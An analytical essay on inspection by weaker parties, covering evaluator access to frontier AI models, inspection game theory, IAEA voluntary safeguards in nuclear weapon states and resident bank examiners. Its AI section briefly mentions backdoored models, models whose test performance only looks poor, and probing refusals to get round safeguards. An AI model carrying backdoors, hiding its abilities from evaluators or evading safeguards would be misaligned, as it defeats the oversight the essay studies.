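# Inspecting a Party More Powerful Than the Inspector

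## What makes an inspector weaker than the party it inspects

An inspector examines another party's facilities, records or systems and reports what it finds. Nuclear inspectors measure the fuel in a state's civil reactors to check that none has gone into bombs. Bank supervisors read loan files, and audit regulators review the work of accounting firms. In the last few years, government institutes and nonprofits have begun to test the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies that build these models are called frontier developers.

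Some inspected parties have more money, staff, knowledge or political weight than their inspectors, and some of these can refuse access and carry on much as before. Access means what the inspector can see, test, copy and ask about, when, and for how long. A party that refuses it may lose a licence, a market, a customer or some of its reputation, or it may lose very little. A restaurant that turns away the health inspector loses its licence, so it lets the inspector in.

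### Kinds of weakness

Some inspectors have no legal right of access and work by permission, which the inspected party can withdraw or narrow. That party then usually also chooses which sites, records or models the inspector examines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear material, inspects in the five recognised nuclear weapon states only at facilities that those states have offered. Outside testing of AI also depends largely on permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

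The right to inspect is worth less if the findings have no consequences. An inspector with no power to impose sanctions can publish its findings or pass them to a body that has that power, but it depends on others to act on them.

A regulator can be short of expertise, with nobody who understands a bank's trading models, or short of staff, with excellent people but too few to read everything they receive. A short deadline limits an inspection in the same way as a small staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It adds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

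An inspector is also weaker when it depends on the inspected party for the information it needs. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation is only as reliable as the company making it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, based partly on how much the auditor takes on trust. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

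An inspector also needs political support when the inspected party complains. If the finance ministry wants a bank to grow, or a legislature can cut the inspector's budget after a call from the company, the inspector has a reason to soften a finding it is legally entitled to make.

An inspector can be strong on one of these counts and weak on another. American bank examiners have the legal power to open a bank's books, and some of them work in the bank's own offices, yet they can still miss a loss that nobody at the bank has shown them. A testing body can also be weak while the government that owns it is strong. The United States can tax, prosecute and restrict the exports of any AI company on its soil, but its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set up its testing through voluntary agreements with developers (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework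 for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

### Grades of access to an AI model

A developer can give an evaluator different levels of access to an AI model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguished black-box access, where the evaluator sends queries and studies the outputs, from white-box access, where the evaluator has an unrestricted view of the model's internal workings. They added outside-the-box access, or information about the model's context. Publicly known voluntary audits at the time had mostly looked at inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues have since divided the levels of access further.

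With the lowest level of access, the evaluator queries the finished product as any customer would. Because the product has safeguards, when the model declines a question about pathogens, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to withhold it. Testing a product already on sale also comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

A developer can instead supply a version of the model with reduced safeguards, either one never trained to refuse or one running with its filters off. This shows roughly what a criminal would have after breaking the safeguards. The developer can also share the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, which helps the evaluator distinguish real inability from refusal or from performance that only looks poor. Researchers do not yet agree on how to classify this access. Charnock and colleagues count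 raw reasoning text as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrow their levels, put it one level higher.

A model consists of its architecture and its weights, which are the numbers set by training. An evaluator who can read the weights can look inside the model for patterns, such as those that accompany lying. One who can change them can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen data, to bring out abilities that ordinary questioning missed. Some faults barely show without this kind of access. One is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

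An inspector can also learn from the developer's documents and staff. Training records show how much of the data dealt with dual-use subjects (those useful for both peaceful and harmful ends) and how much of that material got past the filters. With the developer's test reports and transcripts, an evaluator can check whether a reassuring score came from a model that lacks the ability or from a weak test, and whether the company reported only the runs with safeguards switched on. Staff interviews and governance records can shed light on how the company makes decisions, which querying the model cannot reveal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both, arguing that risk also comes from hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm without leaving the company.

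Every grade of access also carries some security risk. Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts. They rated how much each kind of access contributes to different security risks. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps the attack, and "low" means it contributes only a little or indirectly. The table omits combinations they marked as not applicable.

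| Kind of access | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs, including reasoning text | Getting round safeguards | Theft of the model, harmful use, stolen logins, lingering access | Rebuilding the model from know-how, accidental exposure |
| Reading weights and other internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Rebuilding, getting round safeguards, harmful use, stolen logins | None |
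| Changing weights and other internals | Tampering, getting round safeguards, harmful use, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen logins | None |
| Settings and system instructions | None | Getting round safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins, lingering access | Tampering |
| Training data | Rebuilding, accidental exposure | Tampering, harmful use, stolen logins | Getting round safeguards |
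| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Rebuilding, getting round safeguards, stolen logins | Tampering, harmful use |
| Connected tools and systems | Lingering access | Getting round safeguards | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins, lingering access | Theft, tampering, harmful use, accidental exposure | Rebuilding, getting round safeguards |

Hurel and colleagues place querying and test results at the low end of overall risk and the power to change weights at the top. They still rate plain querying high on one risk, because a questioner can learn from the pattern of a model's refusals how to get round them. They rate it medium for theft, because a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers. The rating for test results is the least obvious, because a test report contains no weights, but an attacker could learn from a leaked one where the safeguards failed.

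These are judgments, and Hurel and colleagues themselves call them indicative. Google, which supported the work, is a frontier developer and so could itself be inspected. Many of the examples come from outside third-party evaluation. The closest to a leak by an inspector is LLaMA, a model whose full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, after Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Hurel and colleagues left government regulators out of scope and did not rate staff interviews, where the danger is presumably different, since an employee may say too much or be afraid to say anything.

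Developers can reduce the exposure through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. The evaluator can run analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site with an account that expires automatically. Charnock and colleagues think such measures, many of them routine in other industries, can probably contain the security risks. They concede that someone at the company has to set up and oversee the measures, and that a frontier developer may have nobody to spare.

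### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied inspection since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources verifies that another party follows legal rules it may gain by breaking. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should allocate a fixed number of inspections, for instance among seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. The method later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

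Avenhaus's simplest case is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. If inspectors check almost nobody, passengers ride free, but if they check everybody, nobody dodges the fare and the checks bring in no fines. The fare is f, the fine is b and checking one passenger costs e. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, inspectors check a share f/b of passengers and a share e/b of passengers dodge the fare. With an invented fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 euros and a cost of 1.50 euros per check, inspectors check one passenger in twenty and one in forty rides free. Halving the fine doubles both shares, so an inspector with a weaker sanction has to check more people and still faces more cheating.

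In his arms-control version, a state gains d from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses b from one that the inspector detects. It obeys the treaty if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b). The inspector therefore has to catch more than half of all violations when the gain equals the penalty, and more than four in five when the gain is four times the penalty.

Dresher's game shows how a shortage of inspections weakens an inspector. The inspected party may break the rules once over a number of periods, and it can count the inspector's visits. The inspector scores +1 if it catches the violation, −1 if it misses it and 0 if there is none. Suppose two periods remain and the inspector has one visit left, which it makes in the first period with probability p. If the party waits, it cheats in the second period only if the inspector has already used its visit, so the inspector's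 expected score is −p. If the party cheats at once, the expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The inspector does best when the two are equal, at p = 1/3, which gives an expected score of −1/3. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general formula for the score. With ten periods and one visit, it is −9/11, or about −0.82, close to the −1 expected with no visits. With five visits, it is about −0.20.

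Von Stengel also discusses inspector leadership, an idea Michael Maschler introduced in the 1960s. An inspector who commits in advance to a random schedule does better than one who follows such a schedule without committing to it, because the inspected party then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. An inspector can make this commitment only if it alone decides when to inspect, so it cannot do so when the inspected party sets the dates.

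### When the inspected party can refuse

A passenger in Munich cannot decline the check, and the state in Avenhaus's example has already accepted a system of verification. The following illustration is invented and belongs to none of these works, but it shows what changes once the inspected party can keep the inspector out. Suppose that the party has something to hide. Let C be the burden of the inspection, including staff time and the danger of leaks. Let p be the chance that the inspector detects the problem, q the chance that somebody punishes the finding, S the penalty and R the cost of refusal. The party grants access only if

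C + p·q·S ≤ R

The left side is what the party expects to lose by allowing the inspection, and the right side is what it loses by refusing.

Suppose C = 2, p = 0.5, S = 20 and R = 8. If findings lead to punishment four times in ten, so that q = 0.4, the left side is 2 + 4 = 6 and the party grants access. If a reform doubles q to 0.8, the left side becomes 2 + 8 = 10 and the party refuses. The switch comes at q = 0.6. The party loses 8 by refusing, which is more than the 6 it expected to lose before the reform, but the inspector now sees nothing. A tougher inspector can lose voluntary access in this way unless the party also loses more by refusing. Here R would have to rise to at least 10, perhaps because a licence or a government contract came to depend on admitting the inspector.

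The party can also offer a shallower inspection. With q at 0.8, the left side falls back to 8 if p drops from 0.5 to 0.375. A developer that doesn't want to be seen refusing might therefore let evaluators query the finished product but withhold the weights, or give them a week when they need a month. Anyone who checks only whether an inspection took place will miss these limits.

For a party with nothing to hide, the middle term drops out, and it grants access whenever C is no greater than R. But C can be large even then. The standard case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses, and where that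 trade-off is severe, they expect no agreement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies their argument to AI verification, where a frontier developer has a comparable fear that its weights will be stolen.

The inequality omits false alarms, which would make even an honest party wary, and the value that customers or insurers might place on a clean report. It also omits any second round in which the inspector remembers the first, and it assumes the party is a single mind that knows p and q. Most seriously, it treats R as a fixed number, although much of what the party loses by refusing depends on what other people infer from the refusal.

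Suspicion of those who refuse inspection can push parties to accept it. Parties with clean records let the inspector in, so outsiders suspect the rest. The cleanest of the rest then open up too, and so on until only the worst still refuse. Economists call this unraveling. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) presents a game in which unraveling can fail, even though inspections are cheap and never wrong. A small power may or may not have acquired advanced weapons, and a big power decides whether to attack it. An unarmed small power fears that a clean report would invite the attack. An armed one fears that being found out would make it look like a regime that shares weapons with terrorists. Both have a reason to refuse, so the big power learns little from a refusal.

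The same game has another equilibrium, in which the small power always lets the inspectors in. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. A refusal stands out and harms the refuser if admitting inspectors is customary. If hardly anyone admits them, refusing does little harm, and an inspector who depends on permission has little bargaining power.

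## IAEA inspections in the five recognised nuclear weapon states

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all had nuclear weapons before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and the treaty does not oblige them to admit inspectors. Each has nevertheless signed a voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA, under which the state lists civil facilities it will open to inspection and the IAEA chooses from the list. The IAEA inspects a few of these facilities.

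The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. Inspectors compare a plant's records of its uranium and plutonium with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Only a small fraction of this work takes place in the five nuclear weapon states.

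### Why the treaty exempts the five

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, counts a country as a nuclear weapon state if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, the United States first did so in 1945, the Soviet Union (now Russia) in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The treaty's other members, which numbered 186 in 2022, may not acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can check that none of it goes into bombs.

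The five recognised nuclear weapon states never promised to forgo nuclear weapons, so inspectors have no such promise to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would not forbid France, for example, from moving plutonium from its power programme to its weapons programme.

While governments were negotiating the treaty in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspecting only non-nuclear states would put them at a commercial disadvantage. They expected inspectors to interfere with efficient operation and pick up industrial secrets from their plants and records, while competitors in the nuclear weapon states went uninspected. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes the dispute in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* as a serious obstacle to the treaty by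 the end of that year.

President Lyndon Johnson tried to remove the obstacle on 2 December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those of "direct national security significance". He said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards it was unwilling to accept itself. Two days later the British government made a similar offer. According to the Bureau, which is part of the American government, the two offers did much to win over the industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance.

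The United States and the United Kingdom offered more facilities than the IAEA could afford to inspect. In 1970 and 1971 a committee of nearly 50 governments worked out how safeguards under the new treaty would run and who would pay for them. The two countries had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states together, so inspecting every one would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspection only for facilities that had an advanced design or mattered in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea. Some of the countries that had demanded equal treatment therefore accepted inspections of only a sample, which the IAEA would choose for its commercial relevance.

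Australia and others also wanted every eligible facility to share the burden by keeping records and sending reports. The IAEA feared that the reports alone would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators therefore added a protocol to the American agreement that allows the agency to request accounts and design information from any or all of the remaining facilities without routinely inspecting them.

Timing matters because the IAEA inspects nuclear weapon states by invitation. In 1967 the United States risked losing a treaty it badly wanted if it offered inspectors no access. It presumably had much less to lose by offering little access once the industrial countries had joined.

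### What each state offers

Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026) reproduces the list of inspected facilities from the IAEA's annual report for 2024. The table shows that list alongside what each state offers. Its last column covers the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that widens the IAEA's access. Visits under the protocol are called complementary access.

| State | What it offers | Facilities on the 2024 list | Complementary access |
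|---|---|---|---|
| China | Some civil facilities | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
| France | Certain fuel-cycle plants | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | Some civil facilities | 1 storage facility | None |
| United Kingdom | All civil nuclear material, with exclusions for national security | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities | Limited |
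| United States | All facilities without direct national security significance | 1 storage facility | Similar to that in non-nuclear states |

The total is ten facilities in five countries. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) gives the same numbers and types for 2022.

The American and British agreements both begin with a general offer and one exception. The American text covers nuclear material in all facilities except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. The British text, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018), covers facilities or parts of facilities, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". In both countries the government draws up the list of facilities, so it decides what the exception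 covers.

The United Kingdom may remove a facility from its list at any time, but only for national security reasons and with advance notice. The United States may remove facilities "as it deems appropriate", and in exceptional circumstances without warning. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes this power as a way to remove a facility that has acquired a national security role, but the clause contains no such condition. Either country can also keep a facility on its list and move nuclear material out of it after notifying the IAEA.

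Britain and the United States also differ in how they report to the IAEA. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility the country offers for inspection, according to ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. In the United States, an eligible facility sends such reports only if the IAEA asks for them.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspection system, covers all French facilities that hold civil nuclear material, while the IAEA covers only certain fuel-cycle plants. Seventeen French facilities were subject to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and the agency selected three: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, which separates plutonium from used fuel; the Georges Besse enrichment plant; and a plant at Marcoule that makes fuel containing plutonium. Euratom no longer inspects in the United Kingdom, which has left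 the EU.

Hiroshima Prefecture describes safeguards in China and Russia as limited compared with those in the other three states, but all five agreements share the same basic arrangement. Liou writes in *Legally bound*, an IAEA explainer, that each state offers a list of eligible facilities from which the agency may select. All five agreements also allow states to withdraw material, as shown by the IAEA's yearly conclusion, which provides for withdrawal in every case.

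This gives the IAEA something between a right of access and a permission. In the United States, the IAEA alone chooses facilities from the list, though it must not favour one American company over a similar one. It has a treaty right to inspect the facilities it chooses, but only while they stay on the list, which the inspected state controls. Choosing sites unpredictably is less useful to an inspector if the state can later remove those sites from the list.

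### One American plant, from listing to removal

The Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant in Ohio went through the whole process in two years. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for bombs.

The IAEA can select a US site for inspection only after the US government puts it on a list of eligible facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial plants, while the Department of Energy runs its own. According to NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the government reviews both kinds and lists those it finds have no connection with activities of direct national security significance. The first list, in December 1980, contained more than 200 facilities. The United States added Portsmouth in July 1983, and the IAEA selected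 it the following month.

The agency then has to learn how a selected plant works. NRC's *International Safeguards* explains that the operator of a licensed plant fills in a confidential design information questionnaire, which describes the building and the flow of nuclear material through it. If the government considers part of the design especially sensitive, it can have inspectors study that part on American premises instead of sending it to Vienna. Inspectors may also visit the plant to check the description.

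The IAEA uses a plant's design to define material balance areas, zones in which it can count all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. A document called a facility attachment then sets out how inspection will work at that plant. Under the American agreement, both sides aim to bring these arrangements into force within 90 days. The first ones took about a year, from early 1981 to early 1982, but the agreement allows the IAEA to carry out ad hoc inspections in the meantime.

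The plant's accounts come next. The United States sends the IAEA an initial report of all nuclear material at the site, and later reports each change in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month. After each physical stocktaking, it sends a balance that ends in a figure called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

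In an invented example, a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg, so it should have 1,020 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 1,018 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error or residue in the pipes may explain the gap, so the IAEA states the figure with its limits of accuracy.

The IAEA looks for losses large enough to matter for a weapon. In non-nuclear states, its thresholds are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. Each is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The agency aims to detect a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one to three months, and a loss of less enriched uranium within a year. The American agreement requires the IAEA to follow the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear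 states.

Inspectors visit to check the accounts, usually with advance notice, and an NRC employee normally accompanies them at a licensed plant. They read the records, measure material themselves, watch the operator take samples and check that the plant's instruments work. They use seals to tell whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras to see what has moved. At Portsmouth, inspectors could also enter the centrifuge halls without notice, though their access was limited. The United States can object to any individual inspector, and the IAEA must then propose another. If repeated objections hinder inspection, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can take up the matter.

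The United States must send the IAEA a special report without delay if it thinks that more nuclear material may be missing than the agreed limits allow, or that a broken seal or similar change has made it possible to remove material. The IAEA can then request a special inspection. It can also request one if it finds the information it has received inadequate.

The Department of Energy cancelled the Portsmouth project in June 1985. The nuclear material left the site in July, and the United States took the plant off the eligible list. Removing it was harmless because the plant was closing, but the United States could use the same procedure for a plant about to make bomb material. It would name the facility and the date of removal, and state the quantity and composition of the material inside. Safeguards would end on that date, whether or not the IAEA consented.

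The IAEA can also choose to stop inspecting a facility and leave it on the eligible list. About every two years until 1988, it replaced one fuel plant and two power reactors with others, which spread the burden among American companies. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting only.

A state that wants inspectors out of a building has little need to refuse them, because it can lawfully take the building off the list of facilities open to inspection. The agreement sets no penalty for this, though other governments may draw their own conclusions. If the United States did break the agreement, the Board could call on it to remedy the breach and, if it didn't, report it to the UN Security Council, where all five nuclear weapon states have a veto.

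### Why the IAEA inspects so few

More than 250 facilities licensed by the NRC are eligible for IAEA inspection. Between 1980 and 2005, the IAEA selected and inspected thirteen of them, about one in twenty: six power reactors, five plants that made low-enriched fuel and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. Another NRC page gives the number as twelve. Because of the rotation, the IAEA inspected only a few of them at any one time. When the NRC last reviewed these pages, in December 2020, four licensed facilities were sending accounts under the reporting protocol.

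These figures leave out government sites. In 1981 the IAEA selected a disused government research reactor where the United States stored plutonium, and in the 1990s the IAEA began inspecting material that the United States no longer needed for weapons. The only American facility on the 2024 list is for storage.

The IAEA has few inspectors for its work. The Department of Energy counts about 270, and in 2024 the agency's inspectors had over 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover. The department puts spending on nuclear verification at about €148 million in 2020, or 39 per cent of the agency's budget, and compares this with the New York City police, who spend more than $5 billion a year.

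French figures give a rough idea of how much inspector time wider coverage would need. The IAEA made ten visits to France in 2024 and spent 61 inspector-days there, or about 20 for each of the three selected plants. If 250 American facilities each needed 20 inspector-days, the total would be 5,000 a year, or about 19 for each of the 270 inspectors. This estimate is probably too high, because plants that handle plutonium or enrich uranium need far more inspection time than most reactors. The workload would be heavy, but not obviously more than member states could fund if they wanted to.

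There has been little reason to pay for inspections in the nuclear weapon states. Inspecting a plant in Japan or Brazil can help to show whether the country is keeping its promise not to build a bomb. The United States made no such promise, so inspecting a plant in Ohio cannot serve that purpose. The preamble to the American agreement recognises this, and calls for the IAEA to spend no more than the agreement's limited purpose requires.

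The British regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its 2024 report. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in each of the five states, so outsiders depend on national bodies for these figures. Under its agreements with the United States and Britain, the agency must keep what it learns confidential, apart from necessary reports to its Board and staff. It can release even summarised information about the nuclear material only if both the Board and the inspected state agree.

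### What the IAEA concludes each year

Every year the IAEA states the conclusions that its inspections support, and the wording depends on the kind of agreement a state has. Non-nuclear members of the NPT sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which require them to declare all their nuclear material. Many also have an Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors look for undeclared material and activities.

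For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" for 75 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. To reach this "broader conclusion", the agency has to find no sign that a state has diverted declared material and no sign that it is hiding any. The agency vouched only for declared material in 61 other states with both agreements, where it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared, and in 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. In a statement to the Board in June 2026, the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, again gave the number of broader conclusions as 75, with 63 states still under evaluation.

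For the five nuclear weapon states, the IAEA's conclusion covers only material under safeguards in selected facilities. The IAEA found that this material "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as the agreements allow.

Suppose a nuclear weapon state has 100 civil facilities and lists 60 of them, and the IAEA selects two of those to inspect. At one of them, the state gives notice, removes a tonne of plutonium and makes warheads from it. The IAEA could still truthfully issue its usual conclusion, which would not cover the 58 listed facilities it did not select, the 40 unlisted ones or the military sites. It could not say that the country's civil programme was separate from its weapons programme, and it would not have looked for undeclared material elsewhere.

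The IAEA's statements give more detail in some years. For 2022, it added that France, Russia and the United Kingdom had withdrawn nothing from their selected facilities, but it did not say the same about China or the United States.

The inspections can detect a state removing material from a selected facility without telling the IAEA, and for 2024 the agency found no indication of this in any of the five states. But a state has little reason to remove plutonium secretly when it can withdraw it by letter. This finding is therefore weak evidence that inspections deterred any state, though it does show that the accounts at those facilities passed inspection.

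### The American Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Safeguards at the time focused on the material a state had declared. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol that lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice. They can also visit other parts of the country's nuclear fuel cycle, including research that involves no nuclear material, and take environmental samples at specific locations.

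The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. Since then the NRC has contributed several hundred entries to US declarations. The United States was the first nuclear weapon state to accept complementary access on terms similar to those for non-nuclear-weapon states and, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the first to host such a visit.

The American protocol follows the model but adds a national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep the IAEA away from activities of direct national security significance and from places and information connected with them. In a non-nuclear state this would defeat the purpose of inspections, since inspectors are looking for a secret weapons programme. The exclusion makes more sense in a country whose weapons programme is lawful under the treaty, but it prevents the IAEA from drawing any conclusion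 about the country as a whole, however many civil sites inspectors visit.

Managed access applies inside places that inspectors enter. The NRC explains that the government may hide or exclude from a visit any activity, component, process or proprietary information that it considers sensitive. The operator must then make a reasonable effort to give inspectors the data they need in another way. For example, it might cover a machine and let them measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. The accounting rules similarly let the IAEA, at the request of the United States, draw a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step and check the flow across its boundary.

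Inspectors can determine how much uranium is missing by taking measurements on each side of a covered machine. It is harder to tell what the machine is for, since the cover may hide the answer. For that, inspectors have to rely on samples, records and the government's good faith about what it has covered.

### Are the inspections symbolic?

These inspections are easy to criticise because the five states admit inspectors to only ten facilities in total, can remove any of them from the list at any time, and receive clean reports that do not cover their weapons. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again asked the five to accept comprehensive safeguards. Some other non-nuclear states have asked them to open more facilities to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty less discriminatory.

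The inspections have only symbolic value as a check on weapons, which was not their intended purpose. According to its preamble, the American agreement was meant to encourage other states to join the NPT by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The American government says the offer achieved this before any inspectors arrived. The rotation of the 1980s then gave the offer some substance, because American fuel plants and reactors took turns undergoing the same procedures as their foreign competitors.

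Equal treatment is a much weaker defence of current practice in the United States. The 2024 list includes no American reactor, fuel plant or enrichment plant, while a Japanese company must admit inspectors to all its plants. Four American facilities were sending accounts in 2020, but that is a small burden compared with having inspectors in the plant. The defence is stronger for France and the United Kingdom, where the IAEA inspects enrichment or reprocessing plants that hold valuable industrial secrets. China also has an enrichment plant on the list.

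The inspections also give the IAEA practice. The Department of Energy notes that the agency can use voluntary offers to test new methods and gain experience with advanced equipment. At Portsmouth, inspectors could try unannounced visits to centrifuge halls in a country that already had nuclear weapons, where a mistake would not let anyone build a first bomb. The agency can also save money by measuring and sealing material in a nuclear weapon state before it goes abroad, instead of starting again when it arrives. A few well-chosen plants can provide most of these benefits. Inspectors can learn less from a storage facility than from a working enrichment plant, so the value of the inspections depends on which facilities a state is willing to list.

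The hope that these inspections set a precedent for disarmament rests mostly on what the United States did in the 1990s. President Bill Clinton announced in September 1993 that the country would submit nuclear material it no longer needed for defence to IAEA safeguards. The agency began inspecting highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, two sites that had produced material for American bombs. The government wanted to show that it was dismantling weapons openly and permanently.

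Counting plutonium in a store does not show that anyone has dismantled a warhead, and the agreement lets the United States take the plutonium back. The projects that diluted highly enriched uranium set a stronger precedent, because a government would have to enrich the uranium again before using it in a bomb, whatever its agreement with the IAEA allowed. Hibbs (2024), in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, describes a research project, supported by the British and Norwegian governments, on how to make nuclear disarmament irreversible. It starts from the premise that disarmament will need verification to be credible. The voluntary offers have given the IAEA some experience inside former weapons plants, but any treaty that used the agency to verify disarmament would have to end a state's right to withdraw material by letter.

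## Bank examiners stationed inside the largest US banks

Federal law gives bank supervisors a right of access to the whole company, so an American bank cannot put a trading desk off limits to its examiners the way a nuclear weapon state can with a reactor. For years the largest banks set aside offices for these supervisors. A supervisor who works permanently on one bank, often in its offices, is called a resident examiner. Some AI companies now liken the outside evaluators in their own offices to resident examiners, but resident examiners do not need the bank's permission.

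### What supervisors may see

Regulation means writing rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses, while supervision means checking how a particular bank runs its business and making it fix what it does badly. Examiners can object to a practice that breaks no rule if they judge it unsafe or unsound. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes this work and was written by six employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank is one of twelve regional Reserve Banks that examine banks on behalf of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. The Board and the Reserve Banks together make up the Federal Reserve, or Fed, the US central bank.

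The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 puts a bank's parent company and its subsidiaries under the Fed's supervision and authorises the Fed to collect information and issue orders. Fed examiners can request any report or data the company produces, and in practice they have access to its internal reporting systems and meet its directors and managers regularly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters and examines national banks. Under section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code, its examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, and a bank can forfeit its charter if an affiliated company refuses an examination.

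Refusing the examiners would cost a bank nearly the value of its whole business (R in the inequality from the first section), so it lets them in. The remaining uncertainties are whether they detect a problem (p) and whether anybody acts on it (q).

### How a team works over a year

In early 2016 the New York Fed supervised 12 of the 16 financial companies that the Fed considered largest and most complex, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. It assigned a separate team to each company. In 2014 these teams had 8 to 21 members, 12 on average. Each company also had 2 to 18 Fed specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or trading losses, with an average of 9. Eisenbach and colleagues took the figures from the New York Fed's internal records, in which employees report their own hours, and warn that some entries may be inaccurate.

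A senior officer leads the team and deals with the chief executive and the board. Other members monitor the bank's finances, its main businesses, or functions such as pay and crisis planning. Each year the team assesses the bank's largest risks and chooses what to examine. The bank does not see the team's plan.

Most of the work is continuous monitoring. Examiners meet managers, read the reports the bank prepares for its own executives, and follow up on earlier demands. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. Monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took the equivalent of 113 full-time staff in 2014, out of 189 working on the largest companies.

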